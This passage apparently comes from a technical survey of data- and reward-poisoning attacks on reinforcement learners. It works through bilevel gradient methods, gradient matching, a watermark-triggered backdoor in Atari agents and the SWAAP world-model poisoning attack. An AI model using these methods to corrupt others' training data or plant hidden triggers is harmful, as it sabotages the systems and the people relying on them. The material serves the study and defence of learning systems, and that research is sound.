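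If that margin is positive, the attacker can make any learner with slowly growing regret follow the target in almost all episodes, with total tampering that grows more slowly than the number of episodes. If it is zero or negative, even a standard algorithm without defences resists unless the attacker keeps tampering at a constant rate. This happens, for example, in a single decision with three actions when the target action's features lie halfway between those of the other two. Its estimated reward is then always the average of theirs, so it can never exceed both. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also learned linear features for some standard benchmarks, and their program distinguished the environments that were easy to poison from the others. The proof covers only the linear model, not the original environments.

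The approach also needs a specific target policy. An attacker who wants to ruin a learner and knows the environment can find the worst policy by planning with all rewards reversed, and then target it. But reaching that policy may require large changes, and another policy might do nearly as much harm with much smaller ones. The convex program finds the smallest change that produces one given policy, so comparing all possible targets would again mean searching an exponential number of policies. The smallest attack also tends to leave some target actions ahead by exactly the margin. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) bases its defence on this regularity.

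Size also limits this approach because the program needs a Q value for every state-action pair. Outside linear-quadratic control, the largest problem in these experiments had 100 states. A learner that plays from camera images has far too many states to list.

Finally, all these attacks assume that the learner reaches the optimum, or comes close to it, in the poisoned environment. This is why the attacker can ignore the learner's parameters and often its algorithm, which VA2C-P has to imitate in detail. But a neural network trained with PPO may stop well short of the optimum. Even in the two-state example, one PPO update on the swapped rewards raises the probability of moving only from 0.5 to about 0.6. The constraints describe only the policy at the end of successful training, so an attacker who cares about the policy after a fixed number of updates still has to model the updates.

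## Differentiating through the learner's optimisation

The optimality constraints apply to a learner that finishes training, and they require a specific target policy. An attacker can obtain a gradient to follow by smoothing the learner's choice, differentiating the condition that the learner's solution satisfies, or differentiating the training steps that produce that solution. First-order bilevel methods do not need the derivative of the solution.

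### Smoothing the greedy choice

The two-action learner from earlier has true rewards of 1.0 and 0.8, and the attacker can alter only the reported reward $x$ for the second action. Suppose the learner uses a softmax instead of always taking the better-looking action. It then chooses the second action with probability

$$p = \frac{e^{x/\tau}}{e^{1/\tau} + e^{x/\tau}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(1-x)/\tau}},$$

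where the *temperature* $\tau$ sets how random the choice is. The attacker's loss is the true return, $1 - 0.2p$, and its derivative with respect to $x$ is $-0.2\,p(1-p)/\tau$. At an honest report of 0.8, the slope depends on the temperature:

| Temperature | Probability of second action | Slope of true return |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.450 | $-0.050$ |
| 0.2 | 0.269 | $-0.197$ |
| 0.1 | 0.119 | $-0.210$ |
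| 0.05 | 0.018 | $-0.071$ |
| 0.02 | 0.00005 | $-0.0005$ |

At high temperatures the learner hardly responds to rewards. At low temperatures it is almost greedy, and the slope approaches zero, the value that made the original problem hard. The slope is steepest, at about $-0.22$, near a temperature of 0.13.

These slopes are exact if the learner chooses by softmax at a known temperature. For a greedy learner, they have the right sign but the wrong size. At temperature 0.1, the smoothed model predicts that the learner loses 0.05 when the report rises from 0.80 to 0.95, but the true loss is zero. For a report of 1.05, it predicts a loss of 0.10, but the true loss is 0.20.

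These errors can lead to a useless attack. Suppose the learner faces two identical copies of this decision, and the attacker's changes may have a Euclidean norm of at most 0.25. The two slopes are equal, so gradient descent raises both reports by the same amount, to 0.977. At temperature 0.1, the smoothed model predicts a loss of 0.13 from this attack and only 0.10 from putting the whole change into one report. But neither report reaches 1.0, so a greedy learner loses nothing, whereas it would have lost 0.20 if a single report had been raised to 1.05. At temperature 0.02, the smoothed model ranks the two attacks correctly, but the slope at the starting point is too small to be much use. An attacker who relies on smoothing should therefore test the finished attack on the real greedy rule and try several unequal starting points.

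### Differentiating the optimality condition

A more general method applies to any learner that maximises a smooth objective $J(\theta, \check r)$. At a maximum inside the allowed region, the gradient $\nabla_\theta J$ is zero. When the attacker changes a reward slightly, the best parameters $\theta^*$ have to move so that the gradient stays at zero. Differentiating this condition gives

$$\nabla^2_{\theta\theta} J \;\frac{\partial \theta^*}{\partial \check r} + \nabla^2_{\theta \check r} J = 0.$$

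The matrix $\nabla^2_{\theta\theta} J$ contains the second derivatives with respect to the parameters and is known as the *Hessian*. If it is invertible, the attacker can solve for $\partial\theta^*/\partial\check r$ and apply the chain rule. The result is the *hypergradient*, the derivative of the attacker's loss through the solution of the learner's problem:

$$\frac{d L_A}{d \check r} = \frac{\partial L_A}{\partial \check r} - \big(\nabla^2_{\check r\theta} J\big)\big(\nabla^2_{\theta\theta} J\big)^{-1}\nabla_\theta L_A .$$

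This technique, *implicit differentiation*, was already the usual way to poison simple classifiers when Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) set out to extend poisoning to neural networks in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*.

Applied to the two-action learner, it reproduces the softmax slope. Let the learner maximise its expected reported reward plus a bonus for randomness, measured by the entropy $H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$:

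$$J(p, x) = (1-p) + xp + \tau H(p).$$

The derivative with respect to $p$ is $x - 1 - \tau\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and setting it to zero gives the softmax formula above. The second derivative is $-\tau/(p(1-p))$, or $-0.952$ at temperature 0.1, and the mixed derivative with respect to $p$ and $x$ is 1. So $p$ rises by $1/0.952 = 1.05$ per unit of reported reward, and the true return changes by $-0.2 \times 1.05 = -0.21$. Without the entropy term, the objective is linear in $p$, so its second derivative is zero and the method cannot invert it.

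Inverting the Hessian is a single division when the learner has one parameter, but Muñoz-González and colleagues report that it takes $O(d^3)$ time and $O(d^2)$ memory when there are $d$ parameters. The small policy networks that Sun and colleagues attacked had roughly 5,000 parameters, so a Hessian would have about 25 million entries. A network with a million parameters would have a Hessian with a trillion entries.

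The attacker can avoid building the matrix by first solving the linear system $(\nabla^2_{\theta\theta} J)\,v = \nabla_\theta L_A$ for a single vector $v$, then multiplying $v$ by the mixed derivatives. An iterative solver such as conjugate gradient needs only Hessian-vector products, each of which takes about as much computation as two ordinary gradients. The attacker can use the same $v$ for every reward in the batch, whereas VA2C-P reruns the update once per reward.

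The method fails in several situations that are common in reinforcement learning. One is when the objective has several maximisers, so there is no unique solution to differentiate. In the earlier two-state case, for example, every policy that stays with probability 0.6 or more maximises PPO's clipped objective. The objective is flat there, so its Hessian is zero.

The Hessian can also be singular when the policy is unique. A softmax over one score per action does not change if the learner adds the same constant to every score, so the Hessian always has a direction with no curvature. The usual fix is *damping*, which adds a small amount of curvature in every direction, but this distorts the answer. If the two-action learner has one parameter $\theta$, with $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, a damping of 0.01 changes the slope at temperature 0.1 from $-0.21$ to $-0.11$.

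The derivation assumes that the learner has reached the maximum. Muñoz-González and colleagues considered this a serious obstacle for neural networks, which take a lot of computation to train to the required precision.

### Using the structure of reinforcement learning

A standard analysis of implicit differentiation requires the learner's problem to be strongly convex, or to have a similar property, and reinforcement learning does not satisfy this even with an entropy bonus. Yang, Gao and Yuan (2024), in *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity*, found a way around the problem for environments with finitely many states and actions. With an entropy bonus, the best policy is unique and is a softmax of the Q values. Its derivative is

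$$\frac{\partial \pi^*(a \mid s)}{\partial \check r} = \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\tau}\left(\frac{\partial Q^*(s,a)}{\partial \check r} - \frac{\partial V^*(s)}{\partial \check r}\right).$$

Solving a linear system with the matrix $I - \gamma P$ gives the derivatives of the values without a Hessian, where $P$ holds the transition probabilities between states under the best policy. This matrix is invertible when $\gamma < 1$, and its size depends on the number of states rather than the number of parameters.

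If the attacker alters the reward for one action in one state, $\partial V^*(s)/\partial\check r$ is the expected discounted number of times a learner starting from $s$ collects that reward. In the earlier two-state environment, with a temperature of 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the learner stays with probability 0.731 in either state. The expected discounted number of times it collects the reward for moving in A is 1.57 if it starts in A and 1.11 if it starts in B. Raising that reward slightly lowers the probability of staying in A at a rate of 0.115 per unit of reward, and in B at a rate of 0.081. The probability falls in B because moving from B leads to A, whose value rises more than B's.

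Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, extended this approach to neural network policies and continuous states. Their learner estimates the derivatives of the values much as it estimates the values themselves, treating the derivative of each reward as a reward. The estimate has an error that depends on how closely the network can represent the ideal softmax policy. They also assume that the solution the algorithm finds is isolated and that its Hessian is nonsingular. They point out that without this assumption, the learner's response to a small change may jump or split into several branches, and the gradient is no longer meaningful.

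### Unrolling the training steps

An attacker can drop the assumption that the learner has finished by differentiating the steps it actually takes. Suppose each step is $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha\nabla_\theta J(\theta_t, \check r)$, for $T$ steps. The attacker runs training forwards, sets $v_T = \nabla_\theta L_A(\theta_T)$, and then works backwards from the last step to the first. At each step it

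1. adds $\alpha\,(\nabla^2_{\check r\theta}J)\,v_{t+1}$ to the gradient for the rewards, and
2. sets $v_t = v_{t+1} + \alpha\,(\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}J)\,v_{t+1}$,

with both matrices evaluated at $\theta_t$. This is ordinary backpropagation applied to a training run instead of a network. It involves no inverse, so a singular Hessian does no harm.

The two-action learner shows how much stopping early matters. It starts from $\theta = 0$ and climbs the entropy-regularised objective at temperature 0.1 with a step size of 10. The last column gives the result of applying the implicit formula to the parameters the learner has reached, as if they were optimal.

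| Steps taken | Probability of second action | Slope by unrolling | Slope by implicit formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.378 | $-0.118$ | $-0.344$ |
| 5 | 0.199 | $-0.187$ | $-0.234$ |
| 10 | 0.152 | $-0.183$ | $-0.216$ |
| Until convergence | 0.119 | $-0.210$ | $-0.210$ |

The unrolled slope is exact at every stage. After one step, the implicit formula overstates the effect almost threefold.

The backward pass requires the parameters from every step. A PPO update that makes ten passes over 32 minibatches takes 320 steps. Storing the parameters from all of them takes about 6 megabytes for a policy with 5,000 parameters, but more than a terabyte for one with a billion.

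The attacker can save memory by *truncation*, which means differentiating only the last few steps and treating the earlier parameters as fixed. In the example, keeping the last five of ten steps gives a slope of $-0.13$ instead of $-0.18$. The attacker can also stop the simulated training run early, as Muñoz-González and colleagues did.

Their *back-gradient* method saves further memory by storing only the final parameters and recomputing the earlier ones during the backward pass, running gradient descent in reverse. Exact reversal would need the gradient at $\theta_{t-1}$ to recover $\theta_{t-1}$, so their pseudocode uses the gradient at $\theta_t$ instead, and the errors can build up. If a learner minimises $\theta^2/2$ with a step size of 0.1 for 60 steps, the reversed run ends at only 55% of the original distance from the minimum. PPO implementations usually train with the Adam optimiser,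 which keeps running averages that the attacker would also have to reverse.

In 2017 this was enough to poison a neural network directly for the first time, although the network in the main tests had a single hidden layer of ten units. An attacker who controlled about 15% of a spam filter's training data, which also included 100 clean emails, raised the error to as much as 30% for linear classifiers and 25% for the network. In a digit-recognition test on a linear classifier, adding fewer than 6% poisoned images almost doubled the error. These attacks unrolled between 60 and 200 steps.

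Truncation has since made it feasible to attack much larger models. In *MetaPoison* (2020), Huang, Geiping and colleagues poisoned deep convolutional image classifiers by differentiating through only a few training steps. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026), Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues unrolled longer training runs against smaller models that predict a number, such as the interest rate on a loan. Their attack balances damage against the risk of detection. It harmed both linear models and neural networks with two hidden layers, of 32 and 8 units, and at most about 3,100 parameters.

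The attacker in that study unrolled 30 to 100 steps, and the victim then trained for the same number of steps with the same step size. The gradient therefore covered the victim's whole training run, so the results do not show how well a gradient through 100 steps predicts a learner that trains for 100,000. An attacker who plans for one PPO update at a time has an easier task in this respect, since the update may last only a few hundred steps. But the attacker needs to know the learner's starting parameters and minibatch order, and the gradient still does not account for the jumps that PPO's clip can cause.

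### Requiring the learner to be near its best

First-order bilevel methods use ordinary gradients only. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *BOME! Bilevel Optimization Made Easy*, replace the learner's argmax with a constraint on how well the learner does. Let $J^*(\check r)$ be the highest value of the learner's objective under the poisoned rewards. The attacker then solves

$$\min_{\check r,\,\theta}\ L_A(\check r, \theta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad q(\check r,\theta) = J^*(\check r) - J(\theta, \check r) \le 0 .$$

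The gap $q$ is never negative, so the constraint forces $\theta$ to be one of the learner's best solutions. The attacker now chooses both $\theta$ and the rewards, and the rewards must make $\theta$ optimal for the learner.

This helps because the optimal value $J^*$ has a much simpler derivative than the optimal parameters $\theta^*$. At a maximum, a small shift in the parameters doesn't change $J$ to first order. By Danskin's theorem, the derivative of $J^*$ with respect to the rewards is therefore the derivative of $J$ with the parameters held fixed at $\theta^*$.

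In the two-action example at temperature 0.1, suppose the attacker wants the learner to choose the second action with probability $p = 0.5$. With an honest report, the learner chooses it with probability $p^* = 0.119$, and the attacker's target policy has a value 0.043 below the learner's best. The derivative of this gap with respect to the reported reward is $p^* - p = 0.119 - 0.5 = -0.381$. Raising the reported reward therefore narrows the gap, which reaches zero when the reported reward is 1.0.

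BOME approximates $\theta^*$ by taking ten gradient steps on the learner's objective from the current $\theta$. It treats the result as a constant and updates the rewards and $\theta$ together:

$$(\check r, \theta) \leftarrow (\check r, \theta) - \xi\,(\nabla L_A + \lambda \nabla q), \qquad \lambda = \max\!\left(\eta - \frac{\nabla L_A \cdot \nabla q}{\lVert\nabla q\rVert^2},\ 0\right).$$

Here $\xi$ is the step size and $\eta$ is 0.5 by default. If a step that lowers the attacker's loss already shrinks the gap fast enough, $\lambda$ is zero and the update uses only the attacker's gradient. Otherwise $\lambda$ adds just enough of the learner's gradient to keep the gap shrinking.

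The constraint provides a useful gradient even when the learner is purely greedy. The learner's best value, the larger of 1 and $x$, changes continuously although its choice jumps. If the attacker demands the second action every time, the gap is 0.2 at an honest report and falls steadily as the report rises, reaching zero at 1.0, where the two actions tie. The attacker's problem also minimises over $\theta$, which amounts to assuming that the learner breaks ties in the attacker's favour. A real attack would need a safety margin, for the same reason that Ma and colleagues required one.

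Ye and colleagues also tested BOME on a problem where the inner loss does not depend on one of its two parameters, so every value of that parameter is optimal and the Hessian is singular. BOME still found the correct solution. Their convergence proof for objectives with several local optima covers only the optimum that gradient descent reaches from the current point.

A related method turns the constraint into a penalty. In *On The Sample Complexity Bounds In Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the algorithm trains two policies. One maximises $J$, and the other maximises $J - \sigma L_A$, which gives it a slight preference for what the attacker wants. If $\theta$ and $\theta_\sigma$ are the two results, the gradient for the rewards is

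$$\nabla_{\check r} L_A(\check r, \theta_\sigma) + \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big(\nabla_{\check r} J(\theta, \check r) - \nabla_{\check r} J(\theta_\sigma, \check r)\Big).$$

The published pseudocode has a minus sign before the second term, but it should be a plus when both policies are trained by gradient ascent on their objectives. The method amounts to a finite difference. VA2C-P perturbs one reward at a time, while here the attacker perturbs the learner's objective once and obtains the derivative for every reward from two training runs.

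Choosing $\sigma$ raises the same difficulty as choosing $\Delta$. In the two-action example at temperature 0.1, the true slope is $-0.210$, and the estimate is $-0.212$ with $\sigma = 0.01$ and $-0.226$ with $\sigma = 0.1$. But a smaller $\sigma$ magnifies noise. If each run estimates its probability with a standard error of 0.01, the slope has a standard error of 0.14 at $\sigma = 0.1$ and 1.4 at $\sigma = 0.01$. For a greedy learner, the two runs give identical policies until $\sigma$ exceeds 1.

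### How the methods compare

Researchers have mostly compared these gradients for reinforcement learning by the convergence rates they can prove. Saxena and colleagues show that the number of samples their method needs grows roughly as $\epsilon^{-2}$, where $\epsilon$ is the target error, compared with $\epsilon^{-3}$ for the two-policy method. Reducing the error tenfold would take about 100 times as many samples with their method and 1,000 times as many with the two-policy method. Saxena and colleagues attribute the difference to the trade-off in choosing $\sigma$. These are upper bounds under different assumptions, so they do not show which method would need fewer samples on a given learner.

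*Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) also notes that most analyses of bilevel methods still require smoothness, convexity or some other strong condition on the inner problem. Researchers continue to work on methods that avoid Hessians. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines a penalty with an entropy bonus, and *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies the theory of the first-order approach.

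Ye and colleagues did compare methods, but on supervised tasks. In one test, a network had to learn a series of image-recognition tasks without forgetting the earlier ones. Replacing an unrolled gradient with BOME raised the final accuracy from 78.4% to 80.7% on variants of the MNIST digits. On a set of colour photographs, the improvement was under one percentage point, about equal to the standard error. BOME also ran faster than the implicit and unrolled methods when the inner model had many parameters.

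There is little evidence on this approach for poisoned reinforcement learners. Li and colleagues used a bilevel gradient in their maze, but their inner problem had an explicit solution. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* applies BOME to learners that plan with a model of their environment, but only to find a harmful model, not to choose the poisoned records. RL-IF unrolled PPO, but it traced the influence of unpoisoned data and predicted that influence only weakly.

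No published experiment appears to compare softmax, implicit, unrolled and first-order gradients on the same poisoned reinforcement learner, or to compare any of them with VA2C-P's repeated updates given equal compute. The case for using them against PPO or Q-learning therefore rests on theory, small examples and results from supervised learning.

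## Matching gradients instead of predicting the final policy

The methods so far all try to predict the learner's policy, either after one update or at the end of training. *Gradient matching*, or gradient alignment, aims only to make the learner's next step also serve the attacker. The learner moves its parameters against the gradient of its training loss. If the attacker alters the data until that gradient points the same way as the gradient of the attacker's loss, the learner will reduce the attacker's loss as it reduces its own.

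Geiping, Fowl and colleagues developed gradient matching in *Witches' Brew* (2020) to poison image classifiers. Their attacker wants a classifier to label one particular photo, such as one of an otter, as a dog. The simplest way would be to add that photo to the training data with the label "dog", but a person checking the data would notice. The attacker instead makes faint changes to real photos of dogs, so that training on them moves the classifier's parameters in the same direction as training on the mislabelled otter photo would.

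Let $L_T(\theta; \check D)$ be the learner's training loss on the poisoned data. The attacker holds the parameters $\theta$ fixed and minimises

$$B(\check D) = 1 - \frac{\nabla_\theta L_A(\theta) \cdot \nabla_\theta L_T(\theta; \check D)}{\lVert \nabla_\theta L_A(\theta)\rVert\,\lVert \nabla_\theta L_T(\theta; \check D)\rVert}.$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. $B$ is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are perpendicular and 2 when they are opposed. To reduce $B$, the attacker has to differentiate the training gradient with respect to the data, but doesn't have to invert a Hessian, rerun the update or follow a sequence of training steps.

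The method is closely related to unrolling. Maximising the plain product of the two gradients uses the same derivative as unrolling a single gradient step, except that the gradient of the attacker's loss is measured before the step instead of after it. Avoiding longer unrolling saves a great deal of computation. Geiping and colleagues estimated that MetaPoison, an earlier attack that unrolls a few steps on many networks, needs as much computation as 8,893 passes of ordinary training. Their own attack needs about as much as one pass. It poisoned ImageNet, a collection of over a million photos, in less than four GPU hours, whereas they expected MetaPoison to take more than 500 GPU days.

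The earlier two-step batch, in which the learner moves from A to B and then stays there, shows how matching works with rewards. The clean update changes $\theta_A$ by $-0.225$ and $\theta_B$ by $+0.25$, while the attacker wants both to fall equally. The cosine between these directions is $-0.05$, so the clean update moves slightly away from the attacker's goal. Raising the first reward by 0.141, which uses up an attack power of 0.1, changes the cosine to $+0.02$. The attacker's loss after the update is then 0.9974, the same to four digits as when the attack computed this loss directly.

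Cosine similarity does not depend on the gradients' lengths. In this example, rewards of 1.9 and $-1$ give a cosine of 1, but so do rewards of 0.019 and $-0.01$, which move the parameters only a hundredth as far. Geiping and colleagues chose the cosine because gradients vary so much in length during training that no fixed set of poisoned images could match them throughout. They found that matching both direction and length could work better for small networks.

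### When a matched step helps

Even a perfectly matched step can overshoot. Suppose the gradient of the attacker's loss changes by at most $M$ for each unit that the parameters move, and let $\varphi$ be the angle between the two gradients. A training step of size $\alpha$ lowers the attacker's loss if

$$\alpha M < \cos\varphi\; \frac{\lVert \nabla L_A \rVert}{\lVert \nabla L_T \rVert}.$$

The cosine must therefore be positive, and the step must be short enough that the attacker's loss keeps falling throughout. The main text of *Witches' Brew* inverts the ratio of the two gradients' lengths, but the proof in its appendix has it right. For example, if the attacker's loss is $\theta^2/2$ and $\theta = 0.1$, the loss has a gradient of 0.1 and $M = 1$. With a training gradient of 1 in the same direction, a step size of 0.05 halves $\theta$ and reduces the loss from 0.005 to 0.00125, but a step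 size of 0.5 takes $\theta$ to $-0.4$ and raises the loss to 0.08. The correct condition allows step sizes below 0.1, while the inverted one would allow almost 10.

If the condition holds at every step by some margin, and the cosine stays above a fixed positive value, the gradient of the attacker's loss shrinks to zero. The learner then ends at a point where that loss is flat, though not necessarily low. Keeping the gradients aligned throughout training is hard because the attacker matches them at one set of parameters, and the learner's parameters then change. Geiping and colleagues tracked the alignment while an image network trained on poisoned data and found that its average stayed positive for the whole run, which it did not do with clean data.

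The poisoned images also worked on networks the attacker had never seen. In a benchmark of 100 trials, images made with one type of network fooled newly trained networks of the same type 45% of the time, a second, similar type 36% of the time, and a third type only 8%. When the attacker computed the images on six networks, two of each type, the success rate on the third type rose to 35%.

Gradient matching loses some of these advantages in reinforcement learning. A classifier trains on the same poisoned images in every epoch, but an on-policy learner discards its batch after each update, so the attacker has to compute new changes for every batch. Even within a batch, gradients matched before PPO's first step may no longer match at later steps, and transitions whose objective is already clipped flat add nothing to the policy gradient.

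### Gradients that no data can produce

The attacker may want a gradient that no allowed change to the data can produce. An attacker that alters only rewards is especially limited. In vanilla policy gradient, the update is a weighted sum of the recorded actions' scores (the gradients of their log-probabilities), and the rewards affect only the weights. With a batch of 80 transitions and a policy of 5,000 parameters, every possible update lies in a subspace of at most 80 dimensions. If the attacker's gradient pointed in a random direction, the best expected cosine similarity between it and a possible update would be about $\sqrt{80/5000} \approx 0.13$. Real gradients are not random, and a small positive cosine is enough if the steps are short, but the attacker can rarely expect a close match.

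*Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) measured how much this limit weakens an attacker on image classifiers. It compared an attacker that sends harmful gradients straight to the learner with one that has to send images producing similar gradients. Both knew the network's weights and could recompute their attack at every training step. When harmful gradients made up 1% of each batch, accuracy on ten classes fell to about 10%, no better than guessing, under both plain gradient descent and the Adam optimiser.

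Poisoned images did less damage. With 1% of each batch poisoned, the most effective of three attacks made training collapse in three of four runs under plain gradient descent. Under Adam, no image attack made training collapse, but with 20% poisoned, the network's best accuracy fell from 67% to between 61% and 63%, and reaching it took 17 to 34 passes through the data instead of four. Bouaziz and colleagues attribute this resistance to the way Adam rescales gradients. They did not test reinforcement learners, but most PPO implementations also use Adam.

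### Poisoned frames in Atari

Foley, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Execute Order 66*, gave an early demonstration of gradient matching on PPO. Their attacker wants the learner to play an Atari video game normally but take a chosen action $a^\dagger$ in one target state $s^\dagger$, which does not come up in training. The attacker's loss is

$$L_A(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(a^\dagger \mid s^\dagger),$$

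whose gradient is easy to compute for an attacker that knows the learner's current parameters. The attacker alters only the recorded screen images and leaves the actions and rewards alone. It repeatedly adjusts the pixels to reduce $B$, limits every colour value to a maximum change, and keeps the version with the best match.

In Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into bricks, the choice of action in the target state mattered little, and learners trained on clean data chose all four actions about equally. Changing colour values by at most 1 on a scale of 0 to 255 could make a learner choose any of the four without reducing its overall performance.

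Seaquest, which has 18 actions, was harder. Clean learners chose "up-right-fire" in the target state 72% of the time. Foley and colleagues altered 25% of the data and tried to induce four other actions. The percentages are the average probability of the chosen action in the target state, and the rewards are averages per episode.

| Chosen action | Probability, change of up to 1/255 | Reward | Probability, change of up to 8/255 | Reward |
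|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 77.36% | 1,126 | 92.51% | 948 |
| Down | 30.09% | 951 | 65.55% | 858 |
| Up-right | 76.33% | 1,979 | 88.00% | 2,139 |
| Down-left | 78.64% | 927 | 85.34% | 842 |

Without an attack, the probability of "left" was 0.10% and the average reward was about 1,696. An almost invisible change to a quarter of the frames made "left" the dominant action, but it also reduced the learner's reward by a third. The attacker wanted the learner to play normally everywhere else, so this loss counts as a failure. With the smaller change, the probability of "down" stayed well below 50%.

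The learners poisoned to choose "up-right" earned more than the clean baseline. Foley and colleagues suggest that the attack did little harm because "up-right" and "up-right-fire" are nearly the same move, but that similarity does not explain the gain. Each poisoned result is an average over ten trained models, but the clean result is not, and there are no error bars. Ordinary variation between training runs may account for part of the differences.

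In another experiment, the attacker tied the bad behaviour to a watermark of vertical lines that could cover a quarter of the screen in any state. Foley and colleagues compare this to a billboard that makes a self-driving car misbehave on any road where it stands. In Breakout, the attacker altered 5% of the data by at most 8/255. Across 1,024 states with the watermark added, the learners then chose the attacker's action with an average probability between 97% and 99.5%, depending on the action. They still played reasonably well without the watermark. The attack also worked in Seaquest, but performance fell more.

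All these attacks used the learner's own parameters. When the attacker computed its changes on a separate Breakout agent instead, the attack failed, even though it altered all of the data by up to 8/255. The learner had a 0% probability of taking each of the four chosen actions. Foley and colleagues suspect that the two agents had started from different random parameters and were at different stages of training, and they propose computing the changes on several agents at once.

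Sun and colleagues' VA2C-P attack had more success against a hidden learner, but its substitute trained on the same experience as the learner. A separate agent in Breakout collects its own experience, so its gradients may be quite different from the learner's at any given moment.

### Finding a harmful world model

In Atari, the attacker's loss concerned one action in one state, and its gradient was easy to compute. The gradient is harder to get when the attacker wants to ruin a learner that plans. Such a learner has a *world model*, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. A planner tries out sequences of actions in this model and carries out the first action of the best one. To find how a poisoned record affects the return, the attacker would have to trace its effect through the model's training and then through the planner's choice.

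SWAAP, the attack in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, splits this problem into two steps. The attacker first searches for a world model that would make the planner do badly, without yet considering what data could produce it. The attacker then uses gradient matching to push the learner's model towards the harmful one.

The main learner, TD-MPC2, compares 512 candidate action sequences, each three steps long. It has trained its world model on a million clean transitions and is now fine-tuning it on 5,000 new ones. The attacker knows the model's parameters and has a clean copy of the environment for experiments. It may replace the recorded next state in 10% of the new transitions, but may not change the current states, actions or rewards.

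Let $\psi$ be the parameters of the world model and $J(\psi, \theta)$ the return that a policy with parameters $\theta$ would earn if the world behaved as the model predicts. The attacker looks for a $\psi$ for which the policy that maximizes $J$ earns little in the real environment, with a penalty for predictions that differ too much from reality. The attacker solves this bilevel problem with BOME. Each step adjusts the policy to lower its real return and changes the model so that this policy looks closer to optimal.

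Changing the model in a useful way requires the gradient of $J(\psi,\theta)$ with respect to $\psi$. The ordinary policy gradient describes what happens when the policy changes and the world stays the same, but here the policy stays fixed and the predicted world changes. Hu, Sun and Zheng derive the counterpart, which they call the *transition gradient*:

$$\nabla_\psi J(\psi,\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big(r_t + \gamma V_{t+1}(s_{t+1})\big)\, \nabla_\psi \log P_\psi(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\right].$$

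$P_\psi$ is the model's probability for the next state, $r_t$ is the reward, and $V_{t+1}$ is the value of what follows. The formula has the same form as the policy gradient, with the score of a transition in place of the score of an action. If a transition leads to a valuable state, the gradient moves the parameters in a direction that makes that transition more likely.

The derivation applies the product rule to the Bellman equation, splitting the derivative of a state's value into two parts. One comes from the changed probabilities of the next states, and the other is $\gamma$ times the derivative of the next state's value. Expanding that derivative the same way at each step until the horizon $T$ gives the sum.

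For example, suppose an action gives no reward and leads to a state worth 10 with probability $q = 1/(1+e^{-\psi})$ and to a state worth 0 otherwise. Let $\psi = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. The score of reaching the state worth 10 is $1 - q = 0.5$, so the formula gives $0.5 \times 9 \times 0.5 = 2.25$. Differentiating the expected return $9q$ directly gives $9q(1-q)$, which is also 2.25.

TD-MPC2 predicts a single next state rather than probabilities, so the experiments do not use the formula in this form. Instead, the attacker calculates how a small change in the parameters would shift the predicted state and how that shift would change the reward and the value that follows, then combines the two using the chain rule.

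The search takes one to two hours on a single graphics card. Every ten iterations, the attacker has an agent plan with the current harmful model in the real environment. The attacker can then choose a saved version of the model that has small prediction errors and gives the agent a low return.

### Steering the learner towards it

The attacker then selects for poisoning the 10% of fine-tuning transitions whose recorded next state is farthest from the harmful model's prediction. Choosing records at random weakened the attack. In humanoid-walk, a task where a simulated human body walks, the return was 868 with clean data, 822 with random selection, and 775 with this rule.

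The attacker then compares two gradients at the learner's current parameters $\psi_0$. $G_{\text{real}}$ is the gradient that the learner will compute on its poisoned data. $G_{\text{target}}$ is the gradient that would move its predictions towards those of the harmful model, which the attacker estimates from 50,000 clean transitions. It adjusts the poisoned next states $\check s'_i$ to minimise

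$$(1-w)\big(1 - \cos(G_{\text{real}}, G_{\text{target}})\big) + w \sum_i \big(\lVert \check s'_i - s'_i\rVert - \lVert P_{\psi_0}(s_i,a_i) - s'_i\rVert\big)^2 .$$

In the sum, $P_{\psi_0}(s_i,a_i)$ is the next state that the learner's clean model predicts. The sum is smallest when each alteration is about as large as the model's normal prediction error, so that the alterations do not stand out. The weight $w$ sets how much the attacker cares about this, and was 0.9 for most tasks in the main tests.

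Gradients are easier to match by altering next states than by altering rewards. The learner minimises squared prediction error, so its gradient is linear in the recorded next states. Each next state consists of 512 numbers in the learner's internal representation, so the attacker can adjust 256,000 numbers across 500 records. But the attacker matches the gradients only at $\psi_0$, where fine-tuning starts, and the learner then makes 100 to 500 passes over the data.

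Hu, Sun and Zheng compared SWAAP with two alternatives. One aims the matching at random changes to the true next states instead of at the harmful model. The other gives the attacker the unrealistic ability to overwrite the learner's model with the harmful one, which reveals how much harm the attacker loses by working through data. The table lists average returns over ten seeds for six of the twelve tasks:

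| Task | Clean data | Random target | SWAAP | Model overwritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog-run | 637 | 607 | 478 | 270 |
| humanoid-run | 584 | 567 | 515 | 189 |
| cheetah-run | 838 | 830 | 806 | 389 |
| push | 1,784 | 1,476 | 1,641 | 1,464 |
| soccer | 1,724 | 1,711 | 1,479 | 1,555 |
| stack-cube | 170 | 137 | 141 | 106 |

SWAAP reduced the return in every task, but by widely varying amounts. The loss was 43% as large as with overwriting in dog-run, and only 7% as large in cheetah-run. Across the twelve tasks, the median loss of return was 11% with SWAAP and 36% with overwriting. SWAAP reduced the return more than overwriting did in soccer, but the difference was smaller than the variation between seeds.

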